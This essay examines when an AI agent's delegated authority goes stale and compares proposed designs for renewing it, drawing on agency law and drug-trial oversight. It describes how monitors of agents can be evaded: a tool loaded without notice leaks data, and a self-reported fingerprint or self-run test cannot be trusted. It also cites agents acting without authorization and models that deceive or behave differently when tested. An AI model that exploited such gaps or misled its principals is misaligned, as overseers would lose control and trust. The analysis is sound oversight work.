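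Scheduled agents run with nobody present. Anthropic's Cowork saves the user's prompt for a recurring task and runs it each time, and Claude Code's cloud tasks run even when the user's computer is off. Because nobody is there to answer a permission request, Mistral AI's *Schedule tasks* tells users of its agent to choose "Always allow" beforehand for actions such as sending email. It also suggests limiting unattended runs to reading and summarising where possible. That limit is sensible because a scheduled agent can keep following instructions long after the reasons for them have gone.

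### Three ways a mandate goes stale

Suppose the owner of an online shop lets an agent answer complaints and pay refunds of up to $50 without asking her.

The agent may come to work differently from the one the owner gave permission to. Its supplier might replace the model, or the agent might save a rule in its memory that customers who mention a lawyer always get a refund. It might also gain a new tool, or start passing difficult complaints to a sub-agent that it directs.

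**The task or the surroundings may change.** The shop starts selling children's car seats, so a complaint might now be the first report of a dangerous defect. The agent hasn't changed, but a polite reply and a $50 refund are no longer enough.

**In other cases, only what people know about the agent's effects may change.** After a year, the supplier compares complaints from many shops and finds that the agent refuses 15% of those written in poor English and 10% of similar ones written in fluent English. The agent has done this since its first day, and every refund was within the limit. The doubled bleeding risk in the arthritis trial was also a new finding about an existing effect.

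Software can in principle detect the first two by monitoring the agent and its surroundings, but someone has to study the results to discover the uneven refusals.

### Keeping track of changes in the agent

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the principal list at the start the kinds of change under which a mandate stays valid. She also sets an authority ceiling, which contains every effect the agent could ever be allowed to have under that mandate. A monitor that the agent can't alter checks the list and the ceiling before each action with protected effects, such as changing a file or sending data. If an unlisted change has happened, the monitor suspends the mandate, even if the next action would be harmless.

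The shop owner could, for example, have the mandate stay in force when the agent gets new notes about customers but end when the supplier replaces the model. The agent would then have to stop, even though it still couldn't pay anyone more than $50. That limit caps the size of each mistake, but it is no evidence that the new model handles complaints as well as the one she chose.

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that matter into six classes:

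- the agent's model, instructions or memory
- its tools and access
- its sub-agents
- the phase of the task
- the material that steers it, such as a web page it has started to treat as guidance
- the safeguards around it, such as logging or approval rules

A web page that the agent reads once to answer a question may not matter. But saving a sentence from the page as a rule is a change, because the rule can affect everything the agent does later.

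The monitor can only act on changes it detects. In one of Zhang and Zhang's examples, a coding agent's software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its tests, which it is allowed to do, and the results go to an outside server. The monitor approves each run because its records don't include the new tool. Permitted changes can also create a risk in combination. Adding a software package and editing a settings file might each be harmless but together open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang call this the main open problem in their model.

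Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, deals with agents that use services run by other agents. Here the calling agent consents to the service's terms on behalf of its principal, and three events require it to consent again:

| Trigger | What has changed | What the calling agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy bump | The service has published new terms | Compare them with the old terms and decide again |
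| Capability change | The calling agent has a different model, tools or reasoning settings | Reassess every clause |
| Principal change | The agent now acts for a different person | Consent afresh for that person |

The capability trigger exists because an agent may last only minutes, and its replacement may interpret the same clause differently. The calling agent sends the service a fingerprint, a short code computed from its model, tools and reasoning settings. If the code changes, the agent can't use the service until it consents again. Kadaboina checked these rules with a program that tries every sequence of events up to a set length, and found no sequence that let a changed agent use the service without consenting again.

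That check relies on the calling agent to report its own fingerprint accurately, and the service has no way to verify it. The listed ingredients also don't include memory, so the refund agent could apparently pick up its rule about lawyers and keep the same fingerprint. But a trivial edit to its instructions would force it to reassess everything.

"Re-consent" also differs here in who decides. In research the participant decides again, but here the agent can decide for the person it represents. Suppose the refund agent uses a parcel-tracking service, and the service changes its terms so that it can keep customers' addresses. The core protocol lets the agent accept the new terms without asking the shop owner. Kadaboina notes that under a US model law, contracts made by electronic agents bind the person they act for even if that person doesn't know about them. This is rather like a clinic signing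 an amended consent form for its patient. The protocol leaves the owner a record of what the agent accepted and why, but her mandate to the agent stays in force without being reviewed.

### When the task moves on

An agent's task can become more dangerous even if the agent stays the same. Zhang and Zhang's main example is a coding agent that moves from testing to deployment. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a bug. At first it only needs to read and edit the code and run tests on her computer. Once the fix works, the next steps are to push it to her team's shared copy of the code and then deploy it to the product that customers use. The agent's model, memory and tools may be identical throughout, but a mistake during deployment could take the product offline.

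Zhang and Zhang calculate what the agent may do at any moment with one rule:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what is in both sets. Suppose the developer's ceiling, B, contains reading, editing, testing and pushing, but not deployment. Her list of permitted changes includes the move from testing to pushing, but not the move to deployment.

| What happens | Proposed authority | Active authority | What happens to the mandate |
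|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts on the bug | Read, edit, test | Read, edit, test | Continues |
| It moves on to pushing | Read, edit, test, push | Read, edit, test, push | Continues, if the required evidence is there |
| It moves on to deployment | Read, edit, test, push, deploy | None | Suspended until the developer decides |

If she had put deployment on the list of permitted changes but left it out of B, the mandate would have stayed in force after the last step. The rule would still have removed deployment from the proposal, and the agent could have carried on with the other four activities. Only a new grant from the developer can raise B.

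Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only on evidence that the mandate specifies, such as passing tests. If the agent runs the tests itself, a manipulated agent could produce a pass, so the developer should assume that the agent can reach everything in B. For this reason, Zhang and Zhang advise making the most dangerous permissions depend on something the agent can't produce, such as an outside evaluation or a person's signature.

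Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can take its effects beyond B, as long as the monitor checks every protected action and doesn't underestimate what the action can do. The proof covers effects one at a time, so an agent that may read a password and may also send messages could send the password in a message without exceeding B. They haven't yet measured how often mandates go out of date in practice, or how often their lists would interrupt useful work.

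In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) instead monitor the agent's actions. Their software, ConLeash, sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool call, it works out what the agent would read, where the data would go, how sensitive the data are and what the call would change. The first time the agent tries to search files, for example, ConLeash asks the user to choose a boundary, such as the sales folder. Later searches within that folder go ahead without a question. If the agent tries to search the user's whole home folder, ConLeash asks again, whereas an ordinary "always allow" for the search tool would permit both searches.

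Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 partly synthetic sequences of tool calls. It made the right decision at 98.2% of the steps, let 98.3% of the harmless calls through without asking, and caught 99.4% of those it should have questioned or blocked. But the researchers determined the right decisions by simulating the same consent process, so these figures mainly show that ConLeash follows its own rules.

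They also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed a boundary:

| Method | Crossings caught, of 291 |
|---|---|
| ConLeash | 278 (95.5%) |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 (2.1%) |
| "Always allow" for a tool | 0 |

The comparison is a little unfair because auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user has approved. But the difference can matter. In one session, a developer's agent had been working in one project and then deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary file operation, while ConLeash flagged it.

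In the user study, 16 people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary permission requests. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary requests. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. When Li and colleagues described a case in which auto mode would approve an action and ConLeash would ask for permission, all 16 favored asking.

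The increase in lasting permissions is good only if those permissions stay suitable. Each one had a boundary, which makes it safer than an ordinary "always allow", but ConLeash can't yet handle a time limit such as "allow for today". It stops an agent from going beyond its mandate, but a mandate can go out of date even if the agent stays within it. If the agent got a new model and kept searching the sales folder, ConLeash wouldn't prompt the user. The study also gave each person only nine short tasks, so it can't show whether people would still choose their boundaries carefully after six months.

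### When the surroundings change

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to the evidence that it can be trusted with that authority. Suppose tests show that a trading agent performs well when prices are fairly stable and there are plenty of buyers and sellers. Then a severe disruption hits the market. The agent hasn't changed and the test results are still genuine, but they no longer reliably predict how it will trade.

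Shajari therefore counts evidence only if it is valid and also applicable, which means that the conditions it assumed still hold. Similarly, the arthritis trial's figure for bleeding could be correct but not apply to a participant with a stomach ulcer.

Shajari built a prototype with a simulated broker and switched the market from normal to disrupted:

| | Normal market | Disrupted market |
|---|---|---|
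| Largest order | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Trading with real money | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Agent's role | Places orders itself | Proposes practice orders for a person to approve |

The principal's ceiling was $30,000 throughout. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the agent's earlier authority. Nobody asked the principal to decide again, either then or when the authority first changed, so the software was adjusting automatically within her mandate, not getting new authorization. That seems right for a market that can move faster than a person can answer, provided that she chose the rules for the adjustment.

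Those rules can differ between principals. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent could still trade real money after the same loss of evidence, with a $5,000 limit. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing the dashboard's colour theme had no effect.

An approval can go out of date while an action waits in a queue. Shajari's software numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches the current number to every order it approves. In one test, the agent's authority was reduced after the software had approved an order, and the software rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker.

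Because Shajari supplied the changes directly, these tests show that the software reacts correctly when told of a change, but not that it would detect a real disruption in time. Shajari acknowledges that an unobserved change can leave the old authority in force. Somebody also has to identify the right conditions in advance. If the shop owner had recorded that the refund agent's tests covered only clothing, the arrival of car seats could have reduced its authority; otherwise, the agent would have continued with its authority unchanged.

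### When only the knowledge changes

The uneven refusals are much harder for all four designs:

| Design | The agent changes | The task or surroundings change | Only knowledge of the effects changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang | Caught if the monitor detects it and it isn't on the list | Catches a new phase of the task or weaker safeguards | Not caught |
| Shajari | Caught if it affects the recorded evidence | Caught if someone has recorded the condition | Could respond if someone supplies the finding, but untested |
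| Anumati | Catches a new model, tools or settings, if reported honestly | Catches new terms or a new principal | Not caught |
| ConLeash | Caught only if an action crosses a boundary | Caught only if an action crosses a boundary | Not caught |

None of Zhang and Zhang's six classes covers a new finding about what an agent's ordinary actions do to people. The shop owner could withdraw the mandate if she heard about the refusals, but the monitor wouldn't prompt her to. Under Anumati, the terms, fingerprint and principal are unchanged. With ConLeash, she has already approved every kind of reply and refund the agent makes.

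Only Shajari's design has an obvious way to use the supplier's comparison. It could count as evidence against the claim that the agent treats customers fairly, and the owner's policy could then require her approval for each refusal. But Shajari hasn't tested the design on harms like this, and warns that many social and ethical requirements don't become reliably observable or enforceable just because someone writes them into the rules.

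Slow harms are hard to detect because these designs mostly respond to single actions or detected changes. One refused refund looks the same whether it is a fair decision or part of a harmful pattern. The software may never have a record of the harms that follow. A customer who can't afford to replace a faulty heater might spend the winter in a cold flat, but the shop's records would show only a complaint and a reply.

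Harms spread across many users may be invisible to each of them. Suppose an agent handles a shop's complaints, and each month 10 are in poor English and 10 in fluent English. By the formula used earlier for drug trials, the shop would need about 680 complaints in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between refusal rates of 10% and 15%. Collecting that many would take one shop nearly six years, but a hundred shops using the same agent would need only about three weeks if somebody pooled their results.

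But each owner's software covers only her own agent. Zhang and Zhang leave the problem of authority across populations of agents unsolved, and Shajari leaves to future work the harms that arise when several agents' separately permitted actions combine. The supplier of the refund agent could set up something like a drug trial's monitoring board, and Shajari's design could act on its findings, but none of the four designs provides for anyone to pool evidence from different owners' agents.

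## Whether AI agents should have to return for fresh authorization

Suppose the refund agent's supplier did pool complaints from a hundred shops and discover the uneven refusals. It could notify the owners by email and let their agents carry on, or it could stop the agents from refusing complaints until each owner had decided again whether to allow it. A rule requiring fresh authorization would make the supplier do the second, even for owners who are happy with their agents.

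### Why one permission may not be enough

A hotel owner lets an agent buy food, linen and cleaning products, with limits of $2,000 per order and $20,000 a month. When she agrees, she knows those limits but not which sellers the agent will choose or how it will bargain with them.

She may not know much more later. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that people can't easily tell beforehand whether a general-purpose agent can do a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job well and ethically. An agent also tends to pursue what is easy to measure at the expense of what isn't. The hotel's invoices show the price of tomatoes, but not whether the agent got that price by misleading the grower.

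The owner's circumstances can change too. Shajari notes that an agent's authority may stop being appropriate because someone's attitude to risk has changed. After a bad season, she might no longer be able to afford one wasted $2,000 order.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) makes a similar argument about personal data. An actor who lets a company record her voice for audiobooks can't foresee everything an AI model might later say in that voice, and her consent loses validity as the model evolves. She also can't easily withdraw, because it is very hard to remove her recordings' influence from a trained model. The hotel owner can switch her agent off, so asking her again is more useful than asking the actor again.

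Some proposals would not require people to renew an agent's authorization. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would let a person revoke, at any time, the authority of software that uses her online accounts on her behalf. Revocation should cancel the software's credentials and stop pending actions. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI models of a particular person's mind, would require separate authorization before a designer's AI double moved from drafting her emails to accepting contracts.

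Neither rule would deal with the uneven refusals. The shop owner could revoke the mandate but has no reason to, and the agent's powers haven't grown. Somebody has to tell her about the finding, and a required renewal ensures that she responds to it.

### How much of the research system carries over

| Part | Drug trial | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to report | The consent form promises significant new findings | The supplier could make the same promise in its contract |
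| Independent monitor | A board compares the treatment groups | An outside group could compare many owners' agents |
| Threshold | The finding might affect willingness to continue | The same test works for effects on the owner |
| Form of notice | Conversation, letter, addendum or full consent form | A message, or a page asking her to continue, change or end the mandate |
| Exit | She can leave but can't undo a dose | She can revoke the mandate but can't undo a payment or a disclosure |

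The promise is the easiest part to copy. The supplier has to make it, because the agent in one hotel may have access only to that hotel's records.

An independent monitor is harder to arrange, partly because it needs purchases made without an agent for comparison. Hotels choose whether to use an agent, so those that do may differ from those that don't. The owner could make her own small comparison by having a staff member place one order in 20, chosen at random. If the agent regularly paid more than the staff member for similar goods, the owner would have some evidence of a problem.

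A monitor of purchasing agents would have less reason than a trial's board to keep its results confidential, because releasing them would not compromise a blinded trial. But early differences can be due to chance, as the early difference in deaths in the VALUE trial mostly was. The monitor could tell owners about an early difference and explain how uncertain the finding is, though a finding that weak probably shouldn't halt their agents.

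Giving up an agent may also become harder with time. If the hotel's buyer took another job after the hotel started using the agent, nobody there may know the suppliers any more. The owner would then have to hand the work back to staff gradually, as patients have to taper off some drugs.

### When the harm falls on someone else

Suppose the monitor finds that the agent gets its low prices by making small farms wait 90 days for payment. Two of them have had to lay off workers. The owner reads the report, sees that the arrangement saves her money and renews the mandate.

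The hotel owner's renewal is fully informed, but it doesn't protect the farms. In a drug trial, the woman who learns that the bleeding risk has doubled is the person who might bleed, so she has a reason to protect herself. The news about the farms may give the hotel owner a reason to continue, and she can't consent on the farmers' behalf.

People can be affected by an AI agent they have never dealt with, and it isn't clear whose consent should govern those effects. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* but don't resolve it. The paper reports on a three-day workshop at which 30 experts discussed the risks of AI agents.

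A principal also differs from a research participant in what she is owed. Many trial participants accept a risk for the benefit of future patients, which gives researchers a special duty to look after them. The hotel owner uses the agent for her own benefit, so she could reasonably ask in advance not to be bothered about losses below $500.

The principal shouldn't be able to waive a review of harm to others in the same way. An ethics committee can refuse a study even if every participant would agree to it, and an outside body should likewise decide about serious harm to third parties. For example, a regulator could limit payment terms for every purchasing agent without asking hotel owners to give up the savings one by one. Fresh authorization therefore mainly protects the principal, although it can also make it harder for her to claim she didn't know about the harm.

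### What the law asks of human agents

US law already has rules for when a person's authority to act for someone else ends. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out an influential summary of them. Section 2.01 bases an agent's authority on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants "at the time of taking action". DeMott, who led the Restatement's drafting as its Reporter, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that an agent has to read the principal's instructions in light of the principal's present wishes.

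Sections 8.11 and 3.09 matter most for renewal. Section 8.11, which Kolt quotes, requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. Under section 3.09, the agent's authority ends on terms the two have agreed, such as an expiry date, or when circumstances arise from which the agent should conclude that the principal "no longer would assent".

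Suppose a human buyer for the hotel hears that its fish wholesaler has been relabelling old fish. He has to tell the owner. If he ought to realise that she would no longer want to buy there, his authority to do so ends even if she hasn't said anything. He must stop buying there, and can ask her for a new decision.

Section 8.11 therefore works like a notification. Section 3.09 goes further than a request for re-consent, because the old permission lapses by itself. Its wording best fits a case where the wholesaler has just started relabelling its fish. If the wholesaler had always relabelled them, only the owner's knowledge would have changed. But the discovery is arguably a new circumstance too, and the owner is just as unlikely to want the fish in either case.

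The law is stricter about an agent's disloyalty. If the buyer wants to take a commission from the wholesaler, section 8.06 requires him to get the owner's consent in good faith and tell her the material facts, unless she has indicated she doesn't want to know them. Her consent must also concern a specific act or a type of act she could reasonably expect. DeMott contrasts this with the general consent behind an ordinary grant of authority, which remains in effect and can bind the principal to a deal she would by then prefer to avoid.

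The hotel may still be bound by the buyer's orders after his authority ends. Under section 3.11, a seller who reasonably believes the buyer still has authority can often hold the hotel to the deal. Similarly, if an AI agent kept ordering after its mandate lapsed, the owner might still have to pay. For the lapse to protect the owner, the sellers or the payment processor would need to know about it.

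These rules are harder to apply when the agent is software. Kolt asks whether an AI agent should have to seek its user's consent periodically, and how often, but notes that researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI model "knows". This makes the duty to inform difficult to apply, because it is unclear what the model should have told anyone. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares a human agent's authority to a software specification whose gaps the law fills by allowing the agent to do what it reasonably understands the task to need. An AI agent may understand the task differently from its principal.

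*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested whether AI agents notice when their authority changes. The agents were told to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. One GPT model completed the task without authorization in 25 of the 36 runs where its authority changed partway through. When it had a tool for checking the current status, it used the tool in 34 runs and acted without authorization in two. The other models used the tool in at most half of their runs and improved little.

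An agent can look up an approval much more easily than it can work out what an owner would think about relabelled fish, so it would be unwise to rely on agents to recognise when section 3.09 applies. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for technical ways to do so, such as controls in the interfaces through which an agent uses other services. For example, the hotel's payment service could reject every order placed after the mandate lapsed, even if the agent still treated the mandate as valid.

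### Approval fatigue

The most common objection to asking again for authorization is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports Anthropic's earlier finding that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic.

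A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If 97% of the requests were harmless, someone who read every one carefully would approve 97% of them. How people respond to the dangerous requests is more informative.

In one such test, relayed in a blog post by Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions, but the gap is very large. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they had only just started, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Many users may not recognise a dangerous command.

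Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Some of those users probably just wanted a different plan. Still, people seem more willing to intervene when they see the whole job than when they see one command at a time.

Renewing an agent's authorization is more like approving a plan than approving a single command. If the hotel's agent places 40 orders a month and asks about each one, the owner gets 480 requests a year. If it asks her about the mandate only four times a year, and explains each time what has changed, she is much more likely to read the requests. Jenkins and colleagues also warn against asking about every decision, because cookie banners have taught people to click without reading. They suggest asking when an agent departs from its expected path, but don't specify how large the departure should be.

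Experienced users already seem to be moving away from approving every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let the agent work alone for longer but also interrupt it more often. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent whose mistakes are visible, but it wouldn't help with the uneven refusals.

Approval fatigue is therefore a good argument against frequent requests that give people no new information. If an owner had to renew her agent's authorization every time it saved a note to its memory, she would soon experience the same fatigue.

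### Reports from the agent itself

If an owner decides whether to renew an agent's authorization based on the agent's own report, she is relying on evidence from the software she is checking. The report may be wrong because the agent made a mistake or because somebody manipulated the agent. Kolt cites research in which AI models deceived people and strategically withheld information.

Jenkins and colleagues see some promise in agents that flag their own questionable actions and report their part in failures. They also warn that attackers may target that self-monitoring, and that an AI system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

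In Zhang and Zhang's model, an agent's own evidence can never raise the owner's ceiling. A similar rule could work for renewal. An agent's report of a problem can be enough to prompt a new decision, but a clean report shouldn't cancel a review already due. The owner also needs records that the agent can't edit, such as bank statements and the sellers' invoices.

Under this rule, a faulty agent could wear the owner out with constant false alarms. The monitor could pass on urgent reports immediately and group minor ones together.

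### Cost, delay and empty renewals

Each request for fresh authorization takes the principal's time, and too many would defeat the purpose of having an agent. If a supplier replaced its model every month and 300 hotel owners each spent 10 minutes on every renewal, together they would spend 600 hours a year. Kadaboina would let each service choose how often to require re-consent, so a financial service could require it after any change and a low-stakes service only after a new version of its terms.

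Delay can also be dangerous if the new model fixes a security flaw, because an owner is left with the faulty one until she replies. Researchers may act against an immediate hazard before they get the usual approval, and suppliers should likewise be free to install a security fix or reduce an agent's powers straight away and notify the owner afterwards. They would need her agreement first only if a change gave the agent more power or made its behaviour hard to predict.

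The problem is harder when an owner reads the page, doesn't understand it and clicks "renew". In the terms Dickert and colleagues use for research, she has control because she could have refused, but it is doubtful that she has authorized anything.

A clearer page would help, and could show what the agent did since the last renewal, what has changed, what it has cost the owner and what she could do instead. "Your agent paid about 4% more than similar hotels, or $800 a month" is easier to act on than "performance variance detected". Some findings, such as a weakness in how the agent stores passwords, would still be too technical for most owners. Asking an owner to accept that risk mostly moves the blame to her, so the supplier should have to fix the weakness.

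### How many reasonable renewals can add up to a bad result

People want to keep some decisions for themselves. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks across nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. Respondents were more willing to hand over tasks in communication and travel than in mental health, physical health or professional work. In their own words, many favoured letting AI do much of a task while a person stayed involved or kept the final say.

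People were also keener on automation if they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for that task. Those who worried about losing the fulfilment of doing something themselves were less keen. Privacy concerns made no difference once the researchers accounted for other factors.

The link with earlier use has two plausible explanations. People who like automation may use more of it, or using it may make them more comfortable handing over the next task. If the second is true, owners will find each renewal easier to give, whether or not their agents' performance justifies it.

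Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version of this problem, which they call gradual disempowerment: people lose influence through many small handovers to AI, without any AI system having to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and support. As AI takes over more of those roles, that dependence weakens, and people may find it harder to push back.

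In the hotel example, each step can make sense. The agent reorders soap in the first year, chooses suppliers in the second, negotiates their contracts in the third, and plans the menu around food prices by the fourth. Each change saves time, and at each renewal the owner compares the new arrangement with last year's. She never has to decide whether to go from ordering her own soap to having software run her kitchen. By the fourth year, refusing a renewal would also be much harder than at the start, because her staff no longer know how to do the work.

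The result of renewing an agent's authorization also depends on what other people decide. Suppose a region has 1,000 hotels, and each saves $500 a year by letting an agent deal with sellers. Each hotel that does so also gives local wholesalers a little less reason to employ people whom owners can phone when something goes wrong, which costs every hotel $1 a year. Renewing is reasonable for each owner, because her own decision saves her $500 and costs her $1. But if all 1,000 owners renew, each saves $500 and loses $1,000.

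Better information wouldn't solve this, because an owner who refused would give up $500 to save $1. The hotels would have to act together, or a public body would have to look at the total. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest two protections that apply beyond a single mandate: a right to refuse such systems without losing access to work, education, care or public services, and limits on the power a company can gain by deploying thousands of agents.

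Renewal can do more about gradual change within one hotel. At each request, the owner could compare the agent's current powers with both the first mandate and the most recent one. She could also have her staff do the buying for one week a year, to check that they still can. Jenkins and colleagues warn that people may hand over their autonomy too gradually to notice, and a week without the agent would make the change easier to see.

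### Numerical triggers from children's trials

If a monitor is to prompt renewals, someone has to decide how bad a result must be to trigger one. *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials* (Wong and Hsu, 2026) proposes numerical thresholds for trials in which children receive care that uses AI. The table lists some of them.

| Problem | Trigger | Response by the ethics committee | Deadline |
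|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the AI | Any change without prior approval | Suspend enrolment, review the change, consider re-consent | 7 days |
| Poor performance | Accuracy more than 10% below the starting level, or systematic errors in any demographic group | Order an audit and a plan to correct it, consider suspending the trial | 7 days |
| Consent errors | Three improperly signed forms, or one missing parental signature | Check all forms, retrain staff, re-consent affected families | 10 days |
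| Data breach | Any unauthorized access | Investigate, notify participants as regulations require | 24 hours |

A difference of more than 5% in performance between demographic groups would also prompt a faster review. If the monitoring found such bias, researchers would tell participants in the affected group and let them decide whether to stay. Researchers would need to ask participants for consent again if an update materially changed the risks, or if they wanted to use the data in new ways. High-risk trials would have a review every three or six months, and low-risk trials once a year.

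Wong and Hsu present these figures as starting points that committees should adapt, and nobody has yet tested whether using them protects children better. The paper illustrates the approach with a Taiwanese trial of a speech-therapy app for 100 children aged three to seven. The review found badly completed consent forms and inconsistent screening, which were human errors rather than faults in the AI. The affected families had the study explained again and signed new forms.

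The 5% trigger would cause many false alarms in a trial of that size. Suppose the app assesses 50 boys and 50 girls once each and is right 80% of the time for both. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than five percentage points about 53% of the time. A trigger therefore needs a minimum amount of evidence as well as a minimum gap.

For the hotel's agent, the monitor could ask for a renewal when overpayment exceeded 3% of spending and was unlikely to be due to chance. Copying the rule about any unapproved change would make less sense, since an agent that saves notes to its memory changes every day.

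### Three designs for the same agent

Suppose the hotel's mandate starts on 1 January. From the first day, the agent is too easily persuaded by sellers' descriptions and overpays by about $800 a month. The supplier replaces the model on 1 April, but the new one has the same weakness. An independent monitor reviews orders from 300 hotels twice a year and discovers the overpayment on 30 June.

| Design | When the owner decides | Why she is asked | Overpaid by then |
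|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry after one year | 31 December | The mandate is ending | $9,600 |
| Renewal on specified events | 1 April | The model has changed | $2,400 |
| Renewal on a monitor's report | 30 June | The agent has been overpaying | $4,800 |

The event-based design prompts her first, but only the monitor alerts her to the overpaying. On 1 April, she learns that the agent has a new model, which gives her no particular reason to refuse. In December, she looks at a year of invoices that all seem normal. She would probably renew both times, and the overpaying would continue.

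Like a trial's board, the monitor can miss a harm or find it late. If the new model had been much worse, asking the owner on 1 April could have kept it from handling her money, whereas the monitor might have needed months of bad orders to detect the problem.

Fixed expiry is the crudest of the three and interrupts agents that work well, but it doesn't depend on anyone detecting a problem. A shorter period would reduce the losses but make the requests more routine.

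Because of these differences, a combination is better than any single design. The monitor's report should be the main trigger for fresh authorization where many people use similar agents and somebody can pool their results. A short list of changes that could make the earlier evidence irrelevant, such as a new model or the power to sign contracts, should also trigger it. The mandate should expire after a year or so in case both triggers fail. An agent with a simple task, such as reordering soap, may need only the expiry date.

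### If nobody answers

Suppose the owner is in hospital for a month and sees none of these requests. If her silence counts as yes, the renewal protects her no better than a notification would. If it counts as no and the agent stops at once, the hotel may run out of food.

The better default depends on the reason for asking:

| Reason for asking | Until she replies | After 14 days without a reply |
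|---|---|---|
| The mandate expires in 14 days | The agent works normally | Essential orders only |
| The supplier has a new model | The old model keeps working | Essential orders only |
| The agent has been overpaying | Repeat orders only, with a price limit | Essential orders only |
| A seller's food may be unsafe | The agent stops buying from that seller | Still no orders from that seller |

Essential orders could mean food and cleaning products from existing sellers, at last month's prices, up to a total of $5,000, after which the agent would stop. It would also contact a deputy whom the owner had named at the start.

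The law sometimes lets an agent act when the principal can't be reached. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions agency of necessity, which can arise in narrow circumstances without the principal's consent. Kolt cites a rule that lets a human agent appoint a subagent in an emergency, if the agent can't contact the principal and must protect her interests. But an unread email isn't necessarily an emergency, so it is safer for the owner to approve the list of essential orders when she first gives the mandate.

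*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper on agents whose principals have died or disappeared, points out that current proposals for governing agents assume the principal can be found. Requiring renewal after specified events or a monitor's report relies on the same assumption, unless the rules also say what happens if the principal doesn't respond.

Under the Restatement, a human agent's authority ends when he learns that the principal has died. An AI agent buying for a hotel may never learn that the owner has died, and the hotel's suppliers may be glad to keep filling the agent's orders. If the owner gave the agent a payment card that expires on 31 December, the orders will stop then even if the agent never learns of the death.
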